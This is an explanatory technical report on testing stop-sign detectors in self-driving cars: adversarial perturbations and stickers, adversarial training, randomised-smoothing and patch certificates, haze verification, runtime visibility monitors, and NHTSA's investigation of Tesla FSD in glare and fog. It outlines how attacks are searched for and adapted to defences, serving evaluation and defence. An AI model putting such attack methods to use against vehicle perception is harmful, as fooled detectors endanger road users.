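A norm measures the size of a change to an image. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Neither norm matches what people notice. Tilting a sign by 10 degrees changes many pixels and so has a large norm, but a driver can still read the sign easily.

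The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes as a repeated step. Each time, the software calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back into the permitted set if it has left. A transformation with a single setting doesn't need this method. For example, a tester can try every rotation from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.1 degrees with 201 images. Stickers are harder because one printed pattern has to work throughout the car's approach, so the tester maximises the average loss over many distances and angles.

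Very small changes to an image can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard detector on KITTI, a set of road images with labelled cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They limited the L2 norm of each change to 1 on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Changing 2 percent of the colour values by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 would reach that limit. The detector's mAP fell from 0.798 to between 0.209 and 0.348, depending on the attack. No sticker can make such faint and precise changes, so an attacker would need access to the image data inside the car.

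### How a weak attack produces a false pass

A detector's score under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case score, because a better attack may lower it further. Lébé and colleagues also tested a detector whose design limits how much most of its layers can amplify a change in the image. On KITTI it scored 0.800 on unaltered images. Under attacks with the same budget, it scored 0.763 when the attack tried to make objects vanish and 0.538 when the attack targeted its classification loss. A supplier that ran only the vanishing attack would report a drop of 0.037 instead of 0.262.

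A defence can also make the search fail without removing the weakness. Suppose the software rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before detection. A tiny change in a pixel then usually has no effect on the loss, so the search has no direction to follow and stops. An attacker who knows about the rounding can run the search with a smooth approximation of it and may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks broke many defences that had seemed to work. One was adversarial logit pairing, which later turned out not to increase adversarial robustness, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020).

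Testers therefore have to adapt the attack to the defence. If the car has a filter that removes suspicious patches, they must search for a pattern that gets past the filter and also fools the detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes several rounds of training YOLOv10 against patches and then designing new patches against the hardened detector. Detectors from later rounds resisted better, but against patches from a still later round they recovered only part of their original performance.

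An assessor can check an attack test without repeating it. The detector's score should level off as testers add search steps. If it is still falling, they stopped too early. The score should also drop to zero when testers let the attacker replace the whole image. If the detector still finds a stop sign in that case, the attack software is faulty.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to each batch of images during training, then adjusts the detector to handle the altered images correctly. Mathematically, it minimises the average of the maximum loss. Ten search steps per image add roughly ten passes through the network, which makes training much slower.

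Lébé and colleagues measured the effect on everyday photographs from the Pascal VOC data set, with an L2 budget of 5.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Attack used in training | Attack not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.787 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.641 | 0.333 | 0.151 |
| Adversarially trained, with limited amplification | 0.612 | 0.319 | 0.203 |

Training on attacks helped a great deal against the attack used in training and less against the unfamiliar one. It also lowered the score on unaltered images by about 15 points, which for a stop-sign detector would mean worse performance at ordinary junctions. On KITTI, by contrast, limiting amplification without adversarial training kept performance on unaltered images within about 3 points of the standard detector's. A manufacturer has to measure performance on both attacked and unaltered images of its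 own signs before it can judge whether the added resistance justifies the loss.

### What randomised smoothing proves

Certification proves that no permitted change to an image alters the classifier's answer, instead of searching for a change that does. Randomised smoothing can do this for classifiers of any size. The software adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, and the classifier labels every copy. The most common label becomes the answer.

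If almost all the noisy copies of a stop sign get the label "stop", a small change to the original cannot overturn the majority, because it shifts the whole cloud of copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common label, and pB is the probability of the second most common label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

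The software has to estimate these probabilities from samples. To show with 95 percent confidence that pA is at least 0.99, it must classify about 300 noisy copies and label all of them "stop", by the same calculation as for the 300 encounters with stop signs. At 20 frames per second, that means classifying about 6,000 images a second for one sign.

The table compares the certified radius with some changes to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. The haze figure assumes that the clear pixels differ from the fog colour by 0.4 on average (root mean square).

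| Change | L2 norm | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.4 of a grey level | 0.58 | 1 |
| Every value by one grey level | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| A sticker that changes 1 percent of the values by half their range | 19.4 | 33 |
| Uniform haze that halves the contrast | 78 | 133 |

A certificate with this radius therefore gives almost no assurance against stickers or fog. Within a norm of 0.58, an attacker can change only one value by half its range, and a single colour pixel has three values. More noise would give a larger radius, but it would also hide the sign. To certify against the sticker with the same probabilities, σ would have to be 8.3, more than eight times the full range from black to white. In Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67 to 44 percent. With σ = 1, they could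 certify a radius of 3 for only 12 percent of the images.

A higher-resolution camera does not close the gap. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images can tolerate more noise, but a sticker that covers the same share of the sign also changes more pixels, so the norm of the change grows too.

The theorem does not apply to changes beyond the radius, which may or may not fool the classifier. The title of *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the general warning. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) is part of research extending smoothing from norm-bounded changes to changes in an image's content.

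### Certificates for stickers

A patch certificate holds for any change inside a small region of the image. The usual method covers parts of the image with masks chosen so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is.

Suppose a classifier labels a clean image "stop" under every possible pair of masks, and someone then adds a sticker that changes the label to "speed limit". If the first mask hides the sticker, the label returns to "stop" and stays the same whatever second mask the software adds. Under any other first mask, the label may still be "speed limit", but it changes to "stop" when the second mask hides the sticker. "Stop" is therefore the only label that can stay the same under every second mask, so the software can recover it without knowing where the sticker is.

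This guarantee starts from a clean image, but a car on the road has only the image in front of it, which may already contain a sticker. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify an image in which a sticker has changed the classifier's answer, even if they recover the right label. Their method uses up to four masks at once and can certify such images. On ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1 percent, while the best earlier method failed completely.

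On a stop sign 75 centimetres wide that fills a 224-pixel image, 16 pixels correspond to a sticker about 5 centimetres wide. The certificate also assumes a single square patch. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers in different places, and a square large enough to contain them all would cover much of the sign. Certification also takes a lot of computation. With a set of 36 masks, there are 666 ways to apply one or two of them. To certify a clean image, MRCert needs combinations of up to three masks, which raises the number to 7,806.

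A system that can stop safely may need only a guaranteed warning. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, describe certificates that guarantee this warning for every harmful patched version of a certified image. The warning would indicate that something is wrong with the sign, but not what the sign says.

*ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies object detectors against hiding attacks. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image, blanks out one side of each line, and runs the detector on what remains. Some of these images contain no sticker but still show part of the sign. If the detector recognises that part, no sticker within the threat model can hide the sign. However, a sticker over the middle fifth of the sign's width leaves at most 40 percent of the width visible on either side. A detector that recognises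 signs up to 50 percent hidden, the limit in Hawkins's example, might not recognise one that is at least 60 percent hidden. The certificate also does not cover false signs, and running the detector on many partial images gives it more chances to report one.

### Proofs about haze and light

Verification can also cover a specific type of image change, such as haze, at every strength up to a limit. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method behind Hawkins's haze result. The method uses the earlier fog formula with a single haze level, ε = 1 − t, for the whole image, where 0 is a clear image and 1 is solid haze. It uses similar formulas for contrast and blur.

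In the faster version, the software first tests the image at ε = 0.5. If the label is right, it tests 0.75 next, and if the label is wrong, 0.25. It keeps halving the range in this way, and after nine halvings it has found a point where the label changes from right to wrong, accurate to within 0.002. This search can miss a weakness at lower levels. If a classifier is right at 0.5 but wrong at 0.3, the search moves upwards and never tests 0.3.

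The slower version proves the result by turning the network into a set of equations. A solver then checks whether any haze level from 0 to the limit gives a wrong label a score at least as high as the right one. If none does, the network gives the right label at every level in that range. Paterson and colleagues tried this on 30 images of one type of German speed-limit sign, and the proofs gave the same haze limits as the tests every time. However, the two networks they used were small and only 82 and 85 percent accurate. They tested their best network, which was 98.8 percent accurate, but did not formally verify it.

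The results also show that resistance to small changes does not predict resistance to haze. On one image, the first network withstood an L∞ change of only 0.002 and the second 0.006, but the first kept the right label up to a haze level of 0.623 and the second only up to 0.525. The same happened on another image. On a third, both networks had the same L∞ limit, but the first withstood twice as much haze as the second.

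One class of sign seemed almost unaffected by haze in the two most accurate networks because both gave that label to a solid block of haze colour. If that label were "stop", a stop-sign detector could pass a haze test perfectly and still report stop signs everywhere in thick fog. Testers need to include hazy images without a stop sign to catch this.

Verification tools cannot yet prove the robustness of full-size detectors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems on which these tools competed in July 2026. The traffic-sign networks have at most 1.7 million parameters and take inputs equivalent to images of about 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels. The competition also includes a YOLO detector. In the version described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP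 2025)* (2025), a much smaller network replaces the main part of YOLOv2, and the images measure 52 by 52 pixels. Shrinking a camera image from 1,920 pixels wide to 52 would reduce a stop sign 19 pixels across to half a pixel. The tools have to prove that at least one box still reports the object, which allows any number of false boxes alongside it.

Ladner and colleagues also had to decide when a counterexample is valid, because results very close to the boundary can depend on how a computer rounds numbers. If a car uses a different chip from the one used for the proof, the manufacturer should check that the proof still holds on the car's chip.

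A failed proof is weaker evidence against a network than a counterexample, because a cautious method can fail to certify a network that is robust. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) explains this in its work on verifying networks that locate points on an object under changes in brightness and contrast. A successful proof covers only the neighbourhood of given images. According to *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), nobody can yet give a global guarantee that such a network is correct. Proofs for all 240 stop-sign images in Hawkins's internal test set would therefore not guarantee that the network is correct on the next sign a vehicle encounters.

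### Does training against attacks help in bad weather?

A classifier's robustness depends on which changes its training covers. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 14 types of traffic sign and tested them at five levels of rain. Some training methods used a model that had learned to add realistic weather to clean images. The most demanding method searched for the weather that harmed the classifier's performance most, a form of adversarial training that uses rain instead of small pixel changes.

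| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training on small pixel changes | 54.0% |
| Random rain from the learned model, mild | 66.1% |
| Worst-case rain from the learned model, severe | 62.8% |
| Worst-case rain from the learned model, mild | 70.2% |

Ordinary adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy, while training on the worst cases of mild rain raised it by 12 points. In related tests in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), training on modelled variation raised accuracy by an average of nearly 15 points at the hardest level, even though the classifiers had not trained on images from the harder levels. These tests used cropped signs, so they did not measure whether a system can find the sign. Even 70.2 percent accuracy is far too low for a car.

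Older studies disagreed about whether ordinary adversarial training helps with corrupted images, and the size of the permitted change explains part of this. Kireev and colleagues tested small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. Standard training gave 74.5 percent accuracy. Adversarial training raised it to 82.7 percent when each pixel value could change by up to one grey level, but lowered it to 73.8 percent at the usual limit of eight. In a comparison of training methods at their best settings, all did worse than standard training on fog and contrast corruptions.

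Low contrast may be the reason. In the earlier fog example, the white letters on a distant stop sign were only nine grey levels brighter than the red around them. An attacker who can change every value by eight levels could erase that difference. A network that learns to give the same answer after any such change also learns to ignore differences as small as those that remain in fog.

Results for object detectors show a similar pattern. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) reports that a form of adversarial training improved a driving detector by about 5 percent across corruptions but made it worse in snow and fog. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which compares 61 detectors, found no correlation between resistance to attack and performance on corrupted images. All the detectors scored so low on the worst-case corruptions that a weak relationship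 could have gone undetected. A manufacturer still has no basis for using resistance to attack as evidence of performance on corrupted images, or the reverse.

An adversarial patch can also coincide with bad weather or other natural noise. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a patch alone lowered YOLOv8's mAP from 0.367 to 0.334, and a patch with natural noise lowered it to 0.159. The comparison has no result for noise alone, so it does not show how much the patch contributed to the larger drop. Testers should measure performance on the clean image, with the patch alone, with the weather alone, and with both together.

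### Help from the rest of the car

The car can also drive safely even when an attack fools its detector. The tests of sign memory showed that tracking a sign over time makes it harder to hide, but a pattern that hides the sign until the car is close can still force the car to brake hard. Testers should therefore record whether the car confirms the sign and where it first does so.

A map does not depend on the camera image, so it gives the strongest protection against attacks that hide a permanent sign. If the map contains 98 percent of the stop signs on a route, it would catch 98 percent of the camera's random misses, but an attacker can choose a sign from the missing 2 percent, such as one at new roadworks. The map helps against false signs only if the car can use it to overrule the camera, and a car that ignores every unmapped stop sign would also ignore real ones at roadworks.

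A second camera with the same detector adds little, since the same pattern may fool both. Lidar measures shape, so it can reveal that a picture of a stop sign on a billboard is not a separate octagonal plate, but it is less useful for confirming the message on an altered sign. Bad weather can also weaken this check. In simulated tests in *Safety2Drive* (2025), environmental corruption harmed a lidar detector less than a camera detector, but still harmed the lidar detector in most scenarios. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) cites a detector combining lidar and camera that lost about 43 points in artificial fog and regained about 27 after training on mixed clear and foggy data.

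On mapped roads, combining a map with tracking protects a Level 4 car against hidden signs better than any certificate now available for the detector. False signs need a separate test of the whole car, because a car that stops whenever any source reports a stop sign is also easier to stop with a fake one.

### What each result can support

| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
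|---|---|---|
| A score under a strong attack adapted to the defence | The worst-case score for these changes is no higher than this | No better attack exists |
| Higher scores after adversarial training | The detector resists the tested attacks better | It resists new attacks or works better in fog |
| A smoothing certificate with R = 0.58 | With the stated confidence, no change with an L2 norm below 0.58 alters the label of this image | The classifier resists stickers or fog |
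| A patch certificate | No single patch within the stated limits defeats the system on this image | It resists larger patches, several separate stickers or false signs |
| A formal haze proof | The label of this image holds at every level of uniform haze up to the limit | The detector finds signs in real fog |
| Good results in natural rain and fog | The detector copes with weather like that in the test | It resists deliberate attacks |
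| A car that stops at an altered sign on its map | The map makes up for this camera error at this junction | The car would stop at an altered temporary sign |

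## Detecting when the cameras can no longer see well enough

Tests can show that a stop-sign detector works down to a certain visibility, but that limit protects people only if the car detects when visibility falls below it. Degradation detection, the runtime function that does this, also has to assess how serious the problem is and start a response, such as slowing down or warning the driver. If the view does not improve, the driver or user has to take over, or at Level 4 the car has to reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

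A Level 2 driver should be watching the road, but may have no reason to suspect that the camera can't see well. With sunglasses and a clean windscreen, the driver may have a clear view while the sun blinds the camera. The detector's output doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is the same when the detector misses a stop sign as when there is no sign. The car therefore needs other evidence that its view is poor.

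### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Brightness, contrast, sharpness and blocked parts of the picture | Can miss glare that hides one small sign |
| ODD attributes | Measured conditions, such as rainfall or speed, against the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) | Cannot find errors that happen within the limits |
| Unfamiliar inputs | How much an image differs from the training images | Rejects unusual images that the detector handles well |
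| Model uncertainty | The detector's confidence, internal values and consistency over time | Can miss errors that the detector makes with confidence |

Hawkins's pre-processing monitors image quality with a filter that rejects frames that are too dark or noisy. Such a filter works best when the whole image is bad. A distant stop sign 19 pixels across covers less than 0.02 percent of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so low sun can obscure the sign while the average brightness stays normal. The filter therefore needs to check separate regions of the image, especially the roadside ahead.

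An ODD monitor needs a way to check each limit. A car can measure rain on its windscreen and calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location, but it usually has to estimate fog from the camera images, for example by checking how far away it detects mapped signs. If it normally detects them from 80 metres away but detected the last three only at 40 metres, its view has become worse, whatever the cause.

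Monitors for unfamiliar inputs use out-of-distribution detection, which looks for images unlike those in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* distinguishes changes in how things look, such as night-time images for a detector trained on daytime images, from changes in what the images contain, such as a new type of sign. Developers can build the monitor into the detector or run it as a separate program. A built-in monitor needs less computation, but its performance depends on the detector it is supposed to check.

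One way to measure model uncertainty is to run the detector several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the outputs vary widely, uncertainty is high. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's proof-of-concept software feeds this measure into a probability model together with current readings of weather, light and speed, so that the car's confidence estimate can change when it starts to rain. Other monitors check for objects that vanish or change label between frames, as happened when the Uber car's software tracked Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

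### How well monitors find a detector's errors

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the same task. A small YOLO detector had to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. This resembles finding a stop sign because there is one type of object to detect. In tests on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data, the detector missed the runway, misplaced it or reported a false one in 20 percent of the images.

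The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits for a normal approach. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and rejected images with values that were rare in training. The model monitor compared the detector's internal values with those from its correct detections. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

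| Monitor | Share of the detector's errors rejected | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% |
| Model's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, the two percentages would be about equal. The monitors for ODD attributes and unfamiliar inputs did little better than chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the limits even if the detector gets them right. The model monitor clearly did better, but it missed four out of five errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

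They then added artificial fog to the images. The ODD monitor could not respond to the fog because it had data on the aircraft's position but not the weather. The other two monitors behaved very differently from each other.

| Fog | Images with errors | Unfamiliar inputs: errors rejected / correct results rejected | Model's internal values: errors rejected / correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
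| Light | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |

The monitor for unfamiliar inputs was good at recognising heavy fog but could not predict which foggy images the detector would get wrong. This limitation is acceptable in a car whose ODD excludes heavy fog, because the car should stop driving in it anyway. In a car whose ODD includes light fog, the same monitor would reject about 40 percent of the images, most of which the detector had handled correctly.

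A monitor that works in fog may still miss failures when the view is poor for other reasons. With a medium "frosted" blur, perhaps the closest of the tested effects to a dirty lens, the detector failed on 39 percent of images, and the same monitor rejected only about one in six of those images. A manufacturer needs separate results for the monitor in fog, glare, dust and dirt, as it does for the detector.

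### Asking a language model about the weather

Building a separate monitor for every condition in an ODD takes a lot of work. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, could save some of that work because an engineer can add a condition by describing it. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of these models on 232 road features and conditions, with ten images of each.

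The wording of the prompt strongly affected how many conditions GPT-4o recognised. The model recognised 40 percent when given a plain list of all 232 labels, and 73 percent when the task was split among five "experts", for example one for weather and one for signs, each with step-by-step instructions. Asking the model to check its own first answers lowered the share to 36 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 73 percent of the conditions and GPT-4o 72 percent. For weather alone, Llama 4 Maverick was best at 77 percent, while the smaller Molmo-72B recognised 32 percent. These figures come from mostly daytime pictures chosen to show each condition clearly, whereas a car has to recognise fog while it is still forming, often in the dark. The test also counted only missed conditions, not false alarms.

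On another set of street images with more common features, Gemini found 98 percent of the labelled items, but 29 percent of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92 percent, and 18 percent of its reports were wrong.

Ünal and colleagues consider 73 percent too low for a monitor in a moving car and suggest using the models to check routes in advance, with people reviewing the results. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The computing required is another obstacle, since the best method used about 24,460 tokens (pieces of text) per image, on top of the image itself. Checking ten images a second would take some 880 million tokens an hour. Checking one every five seconds would take about 18 million, and might be frequent enough to catch slowly thickening fog but not sudden glare.

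### How far the car travels before anyone responds

A car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 30 metres if its monitor takes one second to detect fog, and another 75 metres if the driver then needs 2.5 seconds to respond. The total is 105 metres. If visibility is 100 metres and a stopped lorry is just visible when detection begins, the car hits the lorry before the driver touches the brake. Even firm braking at 6 m/s² would need a further 75 metres.

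The 2.5 seconds are an assumption about a reasonably attentive driver, and someone looking at a phone may take much longer. A car that brakes by itself saves this time. The table shows the highest speed from which a car can stop before hitting an obstacle, with equally firm braking whether the driver or the car brakes.

| Distance at which the camera finds the obstacle | Driver brakes after 3.5 seconds | Car brakes after 1 second |
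|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 22 km/h | 44 km/h |
| 50 m | 41 km/h | 69 km/h |
| 100 m | 70 km/h | 105 km/h |
| 200 m | 116 km/h | 156 km/h |

The distance in the left-hand column is usually shorter than the visibility. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, it is only 23 metres for a detector that needs half of a sign's normal contrast, which allows a speed of about 20 km/h with a driver as the fallback.

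The car has to slow down before it loses its view, because no realistic warning can make up for a speed that is already too high. This is sometimes possible because a fog bank is often visible from outside, and the car can calculate that the sun will be straight ahead after the next bend. Slowing from 30 to 20 metres per second shortens the 105 metres to 70.

### False alarms

A monitor that checks ten frames a second for a poor view makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1 percent of them give a false alarm, there will be 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Drivers would soon ignore the warnings, and a driverless car that stopped each time would be useless.

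False alarms, like missed signs, can come in runs, so waiting for three bad frames in a row may not prevent them. If the errors were independent, waiting would reduce false alarms to about one in 28,000 hours, and the car would travel only 6 metres during the extra 0.2 seconds at 30 metres per second. But all 36 bad frames might come from one white lorry that fills the picture for 3.6 seconds. The driver would then get one false alarm an hour, whether the monitor waited for three frames or thirty.

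Real problems are also rare, which makes an alarm harder to trust. Suppose the cameras have a poor view for 0.1 percent of driving time, or 36 frames an hour, and the monitor detects 90 percent of these frames. If it also wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the frames with a good view, it gives about 32 correct warnings and 36 false ones an hour. Even with this low error rate, more than half of its warnings are false.

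*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls for a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than a requirement that the monitor be "robust". For a car, the target should count alarms per hour as well as per frame. It should also state how soon the alarm must come, because a monitor that is allowed to wait until the car is deep in fog can meet almost any accuracy target.

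### What the car should do next

The car can respond to alarms in stages, each with its own threshold. On weak evidence, it can increase its distance to the vehicle ahead, which does little harm if the alarm is false. If the evidence persists, it can slow down and alert the driver. It can reserve stopping for when its view is too poor to continue at any useful speed.

Stopping needs the strictest threshold, because a stopped car can itself be a danger. Ünal and colleagues warn that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is a safety hazard. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so it is unclear whether visibility played any part.

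A fallback also has to work with whatever the car can still sense. Braking gently from 30 metres per second at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds and 150 metres. If the sun blinds the camera at the start of a bend with a radius of 500 metres and the car keeps its wheels straight, it drifts 3.6 metres sideways, about the width of a lane, in the first 60 metres. To stay in its lane, the car needs a map and an accurate position, another sensor, or at least a record of the road it saw before the glare. To reach the hard shoulder, it also has to know whether the next lane is free.

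At Level 2 the driver is the fallback, but needs time to take over. If the system disengages one second after the alert and the driver needs 2.5 seconds, the car travels for 1.5 seconds, or 45 metres at 30 metres per second, with nobody in control. The system should therefore start braking and keep steering until the driver has taken over, even though its view is poor.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

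The best-known case of a suspected failure to detect degraded camera visibility involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras to see the road ahead. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

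According to Notebookcheck, the crashes happened between November 2023 and May 2024 in Arizona, California, Virginia and Ohio. In the first, near Rimrock, Arizona, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Investigators were also looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

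The alleged defect had also become more specific. In 2024 NHTSA asked whether the system reacted appropriately to poor visibility, and by 2026 it was asking whether the system noticed that its view was poor and warned the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system either did not detect the impairment or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

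Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal Arizona crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated systems, and in March it did not yet know which cars had the update.

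Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance that glare causes. NHTSA cites the call in the summary with which it closed the preliminary evaluation, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). If direct photon-counting means working from the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not restore detail in pixels that the sun has already saturated, and fog or dust would still obscure the view. Measurements with low sun behind real objects would show how much it helps.

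Tesla also says that FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. This matches the legal role of a Level 2 driver, but NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had reached its limits. The agency has asked Tesla about 15 public statements, including a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers who believe it less reason to watch for fog.

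The nine crashes show that the system can fail to give a useful warning in conditions that drivers meet regularly, which is enough reason to investigate the design. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would also need to know how far the cars drove on FSD in poor visibility and how many crashes Tesla's records missed. It has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not broken down by weather.

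Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's latest questions. In November it released version 15 of FSD, which changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated. Lower speeds would address the lack of warning time, but only if the software recognises the bad weather soon enough.

### The distances and times to ask for

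The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) make a good checklist for any camera system. NHTSA asks for separate distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the time intervals for each condition and severity in which the system hands over.

| Quantity | What it tells an assessor |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance at which the system detects an object | Whether the car can still stop in time |
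| Greatest distance at which it identifies the object | Whether it can tell a stop sign from another sign in time |
| Time from when the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it | Whether the car can slow down before it gets there |
| Time from recognition to the decision to continue or disengage | How long the car drives on without a decision |
| Time from first detection to the alert | How much of the driver's time the software uses up |
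| Time from the alert to disengagement | Whether the driver has time to take over |
| In a crash, time from the last visibility alert to the impact | Whether the warning was of any use |

An assessor should convert each time into metres at the highest speed the system allows, but should not add up the whole column, because some intervals overlap. The system can sound the alert while it is still deciding whether to disengage. If it takes 0.8 seconds to recognise the fog and another 0.3 seconds to alert the driver, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 33 metres before the driver hears the alert, however long the decision takes.

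NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and whether the car brakes or steers before it disengages. For the monitors, it asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, the thresholds, and the number of training images with fog, glare and dust. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether that led to more misses. A manufacturer that raises the threshold to avoid false alarms should expect a similar question.

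NHTSA has also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and what testing supported the change. Removing the chime makes false alerts less annoying, but a driver who is looking out of the side window will not notice a silent alert when the system really is degraded.

NHTSA's rule for counting crashes is worth copying too. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, so disengaging just before the impact does not keep a crash out of the count. But the request covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, not general rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with, so the answers will not show how well FSD drives on an ordinary wet night.

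NHTSA has also demanded material about an internal Tesla document whose title mentions radar. The agency thinks the document may be relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is not evidence of what Tesla's engineers found.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

The investigation has revived an argument about whether cars should rely on cameras alone. 试驾备忘录 reports Musk's argument that when sensors disagree, the software has to choose between them, and that this ambiguity is a greater risk than depending on one type of sensor. According to the same account, Tesla also found that radar lowered the overall quality of the information. Tesla developed its own high-precision radar, fitted it to some cars and then dropped it. The company relies instead on the large amount of driving data from its customers'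 cars to improve its camera software.

The objection to mixing sensors is sound if the software combines their measurements badly. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, a radar does so with an error of 4 metres, and the errors are independent. A plain average of the two measurements has an error of about 2.1 metres, about twice that of the camera alone. If the software instead weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error, the combined error is 0.97 metres, slightly better than the camera's.

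If fog increases the camera's error to 8 metres, the combined error is about 7.5 metres with the weights for clear weather and 3.6 metres with weights that account for the fog. Adding radar therefore helps most when the cameras are degraded, but only if the car detects the degradation.

Radar can, however, make this detection easier. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera does not, one of them is wrong, and the car has reason to slow down even before it can determine which. Such disagreements, which Musk treats as a source of confusion, are also a warning that a car with only cameras would not get unless its map or other cameras conflicted with the image.

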